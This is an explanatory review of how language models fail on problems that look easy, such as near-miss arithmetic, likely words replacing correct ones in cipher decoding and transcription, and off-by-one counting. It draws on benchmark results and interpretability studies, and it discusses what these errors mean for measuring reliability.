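# Brittleness of language-model reasoning: near-miss errors, how to measure reliability, and what it means for deployment

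## What it means for a language model to be brittle

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to answer questions, write software and do research. The models are brittle, meaning that one may answer most questions in a domain correctly but fail on others that look no harder, so users cannot tell in advance where it will fail. Many of the failures are near misses, which are wrong outputs that differ little from the right one or that look right to a reader who does not check.

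A language model can be brittle even when its average score is high. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes people who get a correct answer to one prompt and a confident wrong answer to a similar-looking one. A model's usefulness therefore depends partly on its average quality and partly on whether people can tell which kinds of prompts it answers reliably.

### How a model produces an answer

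A model handles text as tokens, which are often short words and sometimes fragments of longer ones. It takes in all the tokens so far and computes a score for every token that could come next. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. A 300-token answer therefore takes 300 rounds, and an error in round 20 becomes part of the input to every later round.

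The picking usually involves chance. In sampling, the software draws the next token at random, giving each candidate a chance equal to its probability. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. The software divides every score by T before it computes the probabilities, so that a token i with score s_i has probability

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

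Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature (T) of 1. Lowering T to 0.5 changes these to 94% and 6%, and raising it to 2 changes them to 67% and 33%. As T approaches zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token. At higher temperatures, two runs on the same input can diverge at a single token and reach different answers.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, so its scores for possible next tokens initially reflect what usually comes next. That is a poor guide to answering a hard question, and it helps if the model writes intermediate steps before its final answer. These steps are its chain of thought. Once the model has written "17 × 6 = 102", for example, it can use the 102 in the next step. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained further, typically by rewarding correct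 final answers, to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

A language model's written steps do not always justify its answer. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) covers 39 models and 75 problems in quantum field theory, the physics of particles and fields. The strongest models exceeded 95% accuracy, but some correct answers came with reasoning that did not support them.

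An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps, for example to browse the web, run code or change records. The software that connects the model to its tools is called a harness, and the same model can perform differently in different harnesses.

### Famous theorems and elementary slips

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The communities behind Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and its library Mathlib verified the proof, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided the work closely over a period of months, a point that Marcus (2026) stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*

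Agents need no such guidance for ordinary calculations in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, each with an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. The one it missed required finding a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and no other agent solved it either. The graders at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the experts' solutions.

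Yet models still get elementary questions wrong, and they have had particular trouble with images. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) reports results on 85 visual puzzles, which include counting the regions or tangled loops in an image. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Both models have since had successors, so these scores describe the state of models in mid-2026.

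Some of the contrast comes from people judging different systems. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* (April 2026) reports AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's argument that many people formed their opinion on free, outdated versions of ChatGPT, while others were using the newest models in capable harnesses. Readers can learn little from an anecdote about a silly mistake unless it includes the model's name and a date.

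### Cannot, sometimes cannot, and cannot here

Someone who says that a model "gets counting wrong" may mean that it cannot count, that it counts correctly only in some runs, or that it miscounts only certain inputs. People often fail to distinguish these claims, although they require different evidence and different remedies.

A model that cannot do a task fails on nearly every input, even after repeated attempts. GPT-5.5 came close to this on the visual puzzles. It scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds, though five puzzles per kind provide only weak evidence about any one kind. Inability is inconvenient but seldom misleads users, because they will notice it after trying the task a few times.

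A model that does a task correctly only in some runs makes random errors. It might answer the same question correctly seven times out of ten. Detecting this requires repeating the question, which costs money. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent once with web search and once without, and they warn that another run might give a different score. With web search, for example, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 took the starting data for a problem from a related paper, although the prompt specified other data. It did not make this mistake without web search. With only one run of each kind, we can't tell whether the paper misled the model or the mistake happened by chance.

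A model's errors are systematic when they recur in most runs of certain inputs while the model handles similar inputs well. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) gives a controlled example, using neural networks trained on an artificial task whose correct probabilities the researchers knew. On ordinary data, the average gap between the networks' predictions and the truth was below 0.0003 bits, far under the researchers' threshold of 0.01 bits. On specially constructed inputs, the same networks misplaced up to a quarter of the probability. When they misread categories, the inputs were near the cut-off values between categories. These networks were not chatbots, and the size of the effect may not carry over, but the case shows that a model can have an excellent average and still make large errors on particular inputs.

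Accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in a single run, does not distinguish random from systematic error. A model can score 90% because it has a one-in-ten chance of error on every question, or because it always fails on the same tenth of the questions. Asking a question several times and taking the most common answer usually helps with random error, but not when the model gets the question wrong every time. Brittleness in the strict sense is failure tied to particular inputs. In practice, error is a mix of the two kinds, since a model may fail on one question in one run out of ten and on a similar-looking question in nine out of ten.

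### Near misses

Some near misses are off-by-one errors. For example, a model asked how many days an exhibition is open, if it runs from 3 to 17 March inclusive, might subtract 3 from 17 and answer 14 instead of 15. In a computer program, the same mistake may appear as a variable that is one too high or too low.

In other cases, the model replaces the correct word with a plausible one. Suppose a model has to decode a sentence in which every letter has moved one place forward in the alphabet, a simple case of the shift ciphers researchers have used to study this error. The last word is "ubol", which decodes to "tank", but the model writes "She kept her savings in a bank". Every other word is right, and the sentence makes more sense than the original.

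A model can also choose the wrong method and carry it out correctly. Suppose a user asks for the average speed of a car that drives 60 kilometres at 30 km/h and returns over the same road at 60 km/h. The model averages the two speeds and gets 45 km/h. The arithmetic is correct, but the car took three hours to cover 120 kilometres, so its average speed was 40 km/h.

Errors on research problems can look similar. In the tests by Chandra and colleagues, two weaker agents, running on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the right paper for a problem about black holes but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged on a four-dimensional problem. GLM 5.3 also made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, and the error spread through the rest. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reports a related pattern in invented worlds with altered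 laws, such as one where force equals mass times velocity. Across 105 numerical predictions in two such worlds, the models never got the direction of a change wrong, but they did make errors in the amount, particularly when they had to apply a law in a new domain.

Near misses are harder to catch than nonsense, which a reader can reject without knowing the answer. A near miss has the right form and roughly the right size, and the explanation around it reads well, so it passes the quick checks that people make. To find the error in "14 days" or "45 km/h", the reader has to redo some of the work, often the same work the model was supposed to save. The reader also cannot rely on the model to flag the error. In the invented-worlds experiments, frontier models missed their own recent mistakes at a consistently high rate.

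The best evidence that polish can hide an error comes from a field experiment with an older model. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues gave realistic work to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of them with access to GPT-4. In one business case, the spreadsheet looked complete, but the right recommendation depended on details in the interview notes. Consultants without AI got it right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 alone and 60% for those who also received a short training in how to prompt it. Graders who did not know the correct answer then scored each recommendation for coherence and persuasiveness on a scale of 1 to 10. Among the wrong recommendations, those from consultants with GPT-4 scored roughly one and a half points higher than those from consultants without it. This is fairly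 good evidence that errors made with GPT-4 can look persuasive, but the researchers chose this one task because GPT-4 would struggle with it, so the result doesn't show how often such errors occur.

### The jagged frontier

On 18 other tasks in the same experiment, all about inventing and marketing a new shoe, the consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better results. AI thus helped with some tasks and did harm on others that seemed about equally hard to a person. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the uneven line between the two groups of tasks the "jagged technological frontier". Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence" in July 2024, after a leading model gave the wrong answer when asked which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, thinks that Dell'Acqua and colleagues' 2023 paper probably inspired Karpathy's wording. Karpathy conceded at the time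 that this was possible.

The observation that machine abilities are uneven is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that high-level reasoning was comparatively easy for machines and basic perception hard. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's profile is jagged only by comparison with people, who are uneven in their own way. To measure jaggedness, they subtract the human average from the model's score on each task and divide by the human standard deviation, capping extreme values. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results, so a model that beats people by the same margin on every task scores zero. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above expert humans on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below the human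 average on visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had an index of 0.91, mainly because it had improved at the puzzles. The example only illustrates the method, since two tasks are far too few to characterise a model.

Jaggedness and brittleness overlap, but an index of this kind compares whole kinds of task, and brittleness can exist within a single one. A model could perform equally well in every subject and still fail on a few scattered questions in each. This is arguably worse for users than jaggedness, because they can learn to keep a model away from visual puzzles but have no similar rule for the one date calculation in fifty that it gets wrong. Experience with people is little help in spotting such errors. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that AI systems lack some of the abilities that underlie human performance, so our intuitions about how their behaviour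 carries over from task to task are badly wrong.

Song, Han and Goodman's (2026) survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, classifies failures by type of reasoning and by type of failure. Reasoning is either embodied, meaning that it depends on interaction with the physical world, or non-embodied, which covers informal judgement and formal work such as logic, mathematics and code. Failures are fundamental if they stem from how models are built and trained and appear across many tasks, application-specific if they belong to one domain, and robustness issues if performance looks adequate but changes when someone rewords or reorders the question. Brittleness is closest to the robustness category, but the categories can overlap. For example, weak control over habitual responses is a fundamental failure that often appears as a lack of robustness. The survey cites work that attributes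 it partly to training on next-token prediction, which favours completing familiar patterns. Much of the evidence concerns models as old as GPT-4, so the categories are likely to last longer than the examples. The survey defines a reasoning failure as a response that diverges "significantly" from what is logical, relevant or factually correct. Near misses fit this definition awkwardly, because an answer of 14 days instead of 15 is wrong but diverges only slightly.

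## Substituted words: when the likely answer replaces the true one

In one kind of near miss, a model writes a word that would usually fit instead of the correct one. Researchers have studied this most closely with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to "a" after "z". To decode the message, the reader counts back by the same number.

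Take the encoded word "fgnl" and a shift of 13. If the letters run from a = 0 to z = 25, then f is 5, and 5 − 13 = −8. Adding 26 to wrap around the alphabet gives 18, which is s. In the same way, g (6) becomes 19, or t, n (13) becomes 0, or a, and l (11) becomes 24, or y. The word is "stay". For a letter at position p and a shift of k, the rule is

original position = (p − k) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26.

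The task is useful because researchers can vary its difficulty, its familiarity and the likelihood of the answer separately. A shift of 9 is harder than a shift of 2 because it takes more counting. A shift of 13 takes the most counting, since a person can decode larger shifts by counting forward instead. It is also the most familiar shift, because people use it in online forums to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. The answer can be any string of letters, from "mariner" to "xcbrouw", and a person who had mastered the rule should decode both equally well.

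### Why a likely word can win

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that language models would not do so. They reasoned from the way developers train the models, which is mainly to predict the next word of internet text. Choosing the most probable output for a given input is equivalent to maximising a product of two terms:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

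The first term on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the encoded text. The second measures how common the candidate is as a piece of writing, whatever the input. For a cipher, the first term should be 1 for the correct answer and 0 for everything else, so the second should have no effect. But a trained model only approximates the first term. If it gives a wrong candidate some probability, a large enough difference in the second term can make that candidate score higher than the correct answer.

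Suppose a sentence ends with "a bridge of their owl". Say the letters alone make "owl" nine times as likely as "own", but "own" is a thousand times more common after "of their". Combining the two makes "own" about 111 times as likely as "owl". McCoy and colleagues suppose only that models' errors should look as if the models did this calculation, not that they carry it out internally.

"Embers of Autoregression" tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 sentences from a news site, a less likely set made by swapping in unexpected words, and an even less likely set made by shuffling the words of the second. When the sentences were encoded by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones exactly. Likelihood also mattered without a cipher. When asked to put a reversed list of words back in order, GPT-4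 succeeded 97% of the time if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was a shuffled one.

A more targeted test changed one word in each ordinary sentence to an unlikely word that differed by at most two letters. If likelihood drives the errors, the models should tend to restore the original word, and both models restored it more often than they gave the correct word. GPT-4 turned "owl" into "own", "otters" into "others", "chanted" into "changed" and "monument" into "moment", but it decoded "thanking" correctly even though "thinking" was likelier. Restoring the usual word would be helpful if the input contained a typing error, but here the unusual word was correct.

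GPT-4's output was further from the correct answer when the shift was less familiar. At a shift of 13, its answers were on average 3.4 single-character edits from the correct answer. At a shift of 10, the average was 68.4, and some outputs were famous lines unrelated to the input, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". This fits the formula, because a model that can barely decode the input relies almost entirely on the second term.

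Words from the instructions could also appear in the answer. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time". In another sentence, "a city council" became "a code breaker". General word frequency cannot explain these errors, since "decryption" is much rarer than "decision" and was probable here only because the prompt was about ciphers.

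McCoy and colleagues used simple prompts for most of their experiments and claimed only that some inputs are harder than others, not that models cannot decode the harder ones. In some initial cipher tests, having the model write out its steps improved its decoding but left it far from perfect.

### Likelihood, memory and counting

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) studied prompts of this kind much more extensively, using single words. The researchers joined three-letter and four-letter tokens into seven-letter strings, so that GPT-4 split every word into exactly two tokens. They used an older model, GPT-2, to compute the probability of each string after the words "The word is", and formed five groups, from most to least likely. The top group contained words such as "shrines" and "paywall", and the bottom group contained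 nonsense such as "jsxrouw". Each group had 150 words, 100 for testing the model and 50 for checking the statistical analysis. They encoded every word with each of the 25 shifts.

They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, once each, at a temperature of zero. All are now old models. Most of the detailed analysis concerns GPT-4, and the other two showed similar trends. There were four prompts, each with one worked example:

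- The standard prompt described the cipher and showed an encoded word with its solution, but no steps.
- The text prompt asked the model to decode one letter at a time and then write the whole word.
- The arithmetic prompt supplied the position of every letter and asked the model to subtract the shift and convert the result back to a letter.
- The number prompt posed the same problem with sequences of numbers, so that letters and words played no part.

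With the standard prompt, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. The text prompt raised its average score to 32%, and the arithmetic prompt raised it further. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on number sequences, so it could do the necessary subtraction, and something about working with letters and words was causing the errors.

Prabhakar and colleagues compared the results with those expected from different ways of solving the problem. A system that simply applied the rule would score 100% everywhere. If each step of counting could go wrong, accuracy would fall as the count grew. A system that relied on memory would do best at the common shifts, and one that favoured likely text would do best on likely words. GPT-4's results showed signs of a combination of the last three patterns.

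To separate these influences they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a correct answer change with each factor while the others stay fixed. With p now standing for the probability of a correct answer and k for the shift, it has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁(log-probability of the encoded word) + b₂(log-probability of the answer) + b₃(frequency of the shift in web text) + b₄k + b₅ min(k, 26 − k)

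The last term is the fewest places the model could count, going in either direction. Every factor except the likelihood of the encoded word had a statistically significant effect (p < 10⁻¹⁵). These p-values show that the effects are unlikely to be chance, but they don't measure how large the effects are. They probably overstate the certainty somewhat, because the same words recur at all 25 shifts.

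Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 towards 12 but recovered at the largest shifts, which suggests that GPT-4 sometimes counted forward when that was shorter. It could undo a shift of 25, for instance, by moving one place forward. At shifts of 20 to 23, though, GPT-4 often mixed up the two methods. With a shift of 20, an encoded m stands for s, which is 20 places back or 6 places forward, but moving 6 places back gives g. Errors clustered at this kind of wrong shift, so at least some of the noise came from this confusion and was not random.

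The evidence for memory is that accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, under both the text prompt and the arithmetic prompt, even though this shift requires the most counting. The study's best-known figures are also for this shift, where GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most likely words and 26% of the least likely.

### Answers that contradict their own chain

The text prompt makes the model write each decoded letter, so researchers can compare the chain of thought with the final answer. If the letters are S, T, A, Z, the answer should be STAZ, but a model that favors likely words might write STAY. That would be a mistake if the correct word was STAZ, but it would correct an earlier mistake if the word was STAY and the model had decoded the last letter wrong.

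Both things happened. Prabhakar and colleagues counted the outcomes for the likeliest and least likely words at two shifts, with 100 words in each row:

| Shift | Words | Chain right, answer right | Chain right, answer wrong | Chain wrong, answer right | Chain wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Likely | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| 4 | Unlikely | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| 13 | Likely | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
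| 13 | Unlikely | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

At a shift of 4, GPT-4 wrote a correct reasoning chain for 21 of the unlikely words but gave a wrong answer for 14 of them. When its chain was wrong, it still reached the right answer in 34 of 74 cases for likely words, compared with 1 of 79 for unlikely words.

GPT-4's chains were about as good for unlikely words as for likely ones, with 21 and 26 correct at a shift of 4, and 16 correct for each at a shift of 13. Its final answers differed far more, with 8 correct for unlikely words and 53 for likely ones at a shift of 4, and 26 and 70 at a shift of 13. So nearly all of the difference arose after the model had decoded the letters, when it only had to put them together. The counts are small and come from a single run, but the gaps in final answers are too wide for that to matter much.

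Prabhakar and colleagues report that, across all the shifts, final answers were generally less accurate than the chains, and the loss was larger on unlikely words. Three of the four rows above show the opposite, so whether the pull towards likely words helps or hurts overall depends heavily on which words and shifts a test includes.

Rescues were more common at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 4, even for nonsense words, where likelihood could hardly have helped. The researchers suggest that at 13, GPT-4 could sometimes recall the decoded text directly, without using its chain. This is plausible, though the table alone can't establish it.

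GPT-4 still needed to write out the letters, even though it did not always follow them. When the researchers told it to work through the letters silently and write an asterisk for each, its accuracy dropped to about the level of the standard prompt. The example in the prompt mattered much less, and GPT-4 performed about as well when that example contained wrong letters.

Prabhakar and colleagues take a middle position on whether such models reason or memorise. GPT-4 gave correct answers at rare shifts, which memory alone would not explain, but it also favoured real words, which it would not do if it applied a rule consistently. They call this "probabilistic, memorization-influenced noisy reasoning". One task is a narrow basis for a claim about reasoning in general, but they chose this one because few others let them separate the influences so cleanly.

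A later example from GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, looks like a real case of STAZ and STAY. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), the model had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. It described the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, even though it is nonsense. The first should be "rakibo", but the model wrote an English word that begins with the same two letters.

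### How much of the effect remains

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was an early reasoning model, so its training rewarded more than the prediction of text. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested it on several tasks from *Embers of Autoregression*. On shift ciphers, it scored 92% when the answers were most likely and 47% when they were least likely. GPT-4 had scored 51% and 13%, though without a chain of thought. o1 did much better in both cases, but the gap between them did not shrink. The error rate fell by a much larger proportion for likely answers, from 49% to 8%, than for unlikely ones, from 87% to 53%.

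On all four tasks that varied the likelihood of the answer, o1 also tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. OpenAI hid the text of the chain of thought but disclosed the number of tokens in it.

Task familiarity affected o1 less than earlier models. Those models were much better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. But o1 still did better on the familiar version of a task when the material was harder. With less likely sentences, it decoded text shifted by 13 letters more accurately than text shifted by 12. When every word in a list began with "i", it was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. An easy test can therefore hide a weakness if the model scores close to 100% on both the familiar and unfamiliar versions.

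*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reused the cipher words of Prabhakar and colleagues at all 25 shifts. With a plain instruction to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44.2% and GPT-4o 79.5%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, reached 98.4% at its highest effort setting. But Chen and colleagues used only the most likely of the five groups of words, and o1 had also done well on likely answers while failing on about half of the least likely. Their scores therefore don't show whether the gap between likely and unlikely answers has closed.

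Small models still have strong preferences when the input favours no particular answer. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, asked two versions of Google's Gemma 3 and one of Meta's Llama 3.2 which cipher shift had produced various random strings of letters. Every shift fits a random string equally well, so a neutral model would spread its probability evenly. All three favoured particular shifts, and the larger Gemma model concentrated its probability on one, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3. These models have at most four billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

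McCoy and colleagues mention a simple remedy for ciphers specifically, which is to let the model run code. A program that shifts letters applies the same rule whether or not the result is a real word. But the model may still have to copy the program's output into its answer, and it can make errors there too.

### Copying and transcribing

Some copying errors have causes other than the likelihood of the words. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce long strings made of two symbols. All three failed on a substantial fraction, and accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer inputs. Errors became more common as the strings became more repetitive. They think the models keep their place partly by matching the last few symbols to a similar stretch of the input, and lose it in repetitive strings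 because many stretches match. Attributing an error to likelihood therefore requires evidence that the wrong output was more usual than the correct one.

Old handwriting provides such cases because its spelling often differs from modern spelling. *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*, a historian's report from November 2025, describes a test of Gemini 3 Pro on 50 English-language documents, about 10,000 words, from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The model was instructed to keep the original spelling, capitals and punctuation. Not counting errors in capitals and punctuation, it got 1.33% of the words wrong, which the historian judged comparable to the best human typists.

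In 61% of all errors, including those in capitals and punctuation, the model replaced what was on the page with something statistically more probable, such as a corrected spelling. These errors were rare, since the historian estimated that the model avoided standardising the text about 99% of the time. The model also confused ordinary words 20 times, such as "in" and "on" or "these" and "those". At a temperature of zero, it transcribed each document almost identically every time, so most of these errors were probably systematic.

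Names and numbers accounted for another 6% of the errors, for a different reason. A letter may contain nothing to indicate whether the writer meant 1765 or 1766, so the surrounding text can't help the model read an unclear digit. *CipherBank* (2025), a set of decryption tests, treats wrongly decoded names as a separate category and found that every model made many such errors on two of its ciphers. This shows that names are hard to decode, but not that the models replaced them with likelier names.

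A 2026 follow-up, *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, compared Gemini 3 Pro's transcription with those of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3 Pro made 139 errors, not counting capitals and punctuation. At least one of the other models disagreed with it on 106 of them, which left 33 words that all three misread in the same way. In about a third of these, the models had corrected or modernised the spelling. For instance, all three wrote "Moose" where the writer had put "Mooss".

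That is roughly one word in 900, counting only the corrections that all three models made. The historian attributes them to spellings that are highly improbable given the training data. This fits the cipher results, although nobody measured how likely each spelling was, the way Prabhakar and colleagues did. Two of the models come from Google and one from Anthropic, so using models from different developers did not prevent this error. Someone comparing the three transcriptions would find that they agree on "Moose" and would have to check the manuscript to find the mistake.

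## Off-by-one errors: counting, positions and variables

A model makes an off-by-one error when, for example, it says that a list of eleven items has twelve, returns the sentence next to the one the user asked for, or gives one person the value that belongs to the next person on a list. These errors look alike in the output, but they do not all have the same cause. Much of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose published networks anyone can examine and alter.

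### Counting a short list

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven open-weight models from 2024 or early 2025 could count the items in a bracketed list. The lists had 3 to 15 items and came in five kinds: common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words from several languages mixed together, and random strings such as "7nyh5". Every model received the same 1,300 prompts, 20 for each kind of list at each length, and had to reply with a single number.

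Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-32B correctly counted all 20 lists of ten common words but only 1 of the 20 lists of eleven, for which it usually answered 12. Length alone doesn't explain these errors, because the model got 85% of the fourteen-word lists right. It got none of the fifteen-word lists right and tended to answer 14.

Google's Gemma 2 27B also did worse on odd lengths. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B nearly always counted too low when it was wrong, and OLMo 2 32B kept giving the same few mid-range numbers. The models' errors were distinctive enough that a classifier given 40 wrong answers from one of the seven models could identify it 93% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. Errors can differ even within a model family, since the smaller Gemma 2 9B did not do worse on odd lengths.

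Tokenization, the splitting of text into tokens, is a common explanation for miscounting that is plausible for letters but fits the results for lists poorly. A model asked how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry" receives one or more tokens instead of ten separate letters, so its input does not show the letters it must count. In lists, eleven common words take 11 tokens in Qwen's tokenizer, while one list of eleven random strings took 49. If splitting caused the errors, the random strings should have been the hardest to count, but all seven models counted them more accurately than common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Random strings also differ more from one another, which may make them easier to keep apart, so the comparison does not rule out every explanation based on the input.

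Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, avoided the splitting by repeating "apple" ten times, which came to exactly ten tokens in all five of the small models tested. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14 and Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered 8, each giving the same answer in all ten runs. Putting commas between the words corrected Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but not Llama 3.2 1B. Two larger Qwen models counted the ten apples correctly, but when Venkatesh replaced the one in the middle with "banana" and asked for the number of apples, they answered 10 and 8 instead of 9.

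### Reading the count inside the network

While a model processes a prompt, it holds a long row of numbers for each token and updates them in one layer after another. A linear probe is a formula that researchers fit to these numbers to see whether they contain a particular fact. For a count, it has the form

estimated count = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where the h's are the network's numbers at the point where it is about to answer. The researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that the formula works well on lists of known length, and then test it on other lists. The probe is not part of the model and does not affect its answers.

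Ait Hou and colleagues fitted a probe to each model, using lists of common words, and rounded its estimates to whole numbers. On the lists that a model had counted wrongly, the probe still gave the true count in 85% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. A probe fitted to shuffled lengths was right about 7% of the time, so the formula was not simply flexible enough to fit anything. For Qwen 2.5-32B, the model and the probe come apart at odd lengths:

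| Words in the list | Model correct | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 93% |
| 11 | 5% | 85% |
| 12 | 75% | 75% |
| 13 | 25% | 85% |
| 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 93% |

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so these figures alone do not prove that the model had computed the correct answer. Other measurements, however, suggest that the error arises late in the network. Ait Hou and colleagues translated the state of each layer into a digit prediction. The correct digit scored highest in the middle layers, but a wrong one scored higher towards the end. Venkatesh also traced the error to a late stage in the three models that miscounted apples. A probe could still read the count there, but a block about nine-tenths of the way through the network wrote in a fixed wrong number, and disabling that block changed the answer.

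Researchers do not yet know why a model would prefer 12 to 11. Ait Hou and colleagues could not explain the preferred numbers by how often they occur in training text, although a bias toward likely outputs is an obvious possible cause. Training a model to follow instructions appears to contribute. On common words, Qwen 2.5-32B already scored 47 points higher for even lengths than for odd ones before this training, which widened the gap to 77 points.

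If a late block overrides a correct count, weakening that block should reduce errors. The researchers tested this by multiplying the output of one late block by −0.5. They used half of a model's errors on odd-length lists to choose the block and the other half to test the change. It corrected 20% of the errors in Qwen 2.5-32B and 25% in the 14B version, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. The most likely reason is that the wrong number reaches Gemma's output by a different route. A second method, which pushed the internal state from the wrong count towards the right one, corrected some of Gemma's errors, but it also cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 35% on lists it had previously counted correctly.

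Neither method is a practical fix. Even in Qwen 2.5-32B, the first method corrected 84 answers but introduced errors in 182 others. An early trial on eight of Gemma's errors had suggested a success rate of about 69%, so results from small samples can be badly misleading in this kind of work.

Telling the models to list the items before giving the number worked far better. With that prompt, Qwen 2.5-32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B all scored 97% or more. Reasoning without that instruction was not enough for one of the seven models, a version of Qwen trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It wrote a chain of thought under the ordinary prompt but got only 45% of the common-word lists right.

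### Counting until the model fails

*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) measures how far models can count accurately. The prompt contains a row of identical letters, "a, a, a, …", and the model must return the exact number. Dai and Fan start with one letter, add one at a time and ask once at each length, giving no credit for close answers. A model's counting capacity is the length that best divides its results into mostly correct answers for shorter rows and mostly wrong answers for longer ones.

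To find it, they try every possible dividing point. Say a record has n replies, of which c₁ are right among the first k and c₂ among the rest, so that the success rates are p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/(n − k). The fit of a division at k is

ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

The capacity is the k with the highest value, provided that p₁ is above one half, p₂ is below one half, and the division fits clearly better than a single success rate for the whole record. A single mistake therefore does not set the limit, which matters because in 284 of the 296 measurements the model answered correctly at some length beyond its first mistake.

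Dai and Fan tested 205 models, some of them both with and without reasoning. Every measurement that produced a definite result showed a limit on how far the model could count. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. Among models from 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352, Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 95. The GPT-6 models are not in the catalogue. Newer models do not always count further. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 622 with reasoning, but its successor, Opus 4.7, reached only 156. Repeated measurements of one model can differ by 20% to 30%, so smaller gaps between models mean little.

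Accuracy typically falls abruptly, from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch about a tenth as long as the capacity. Past this limit, many answers are no longer near misses. Some are round numbers unrelated to the true count. Others are wrong by a fixed round amount. In one test, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors past the limit, and its last digit was usually right. An answer of 197 for 297 letters is far off but would pass a check of the last two digits.

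The limit also depends on how the sequence is written. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89 when commas separated the letters and 19 when section signs (§) did. Tokenization explains little of this either, since the number of tokens per item accounted for about 1% of the variation within a model across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the sequence.

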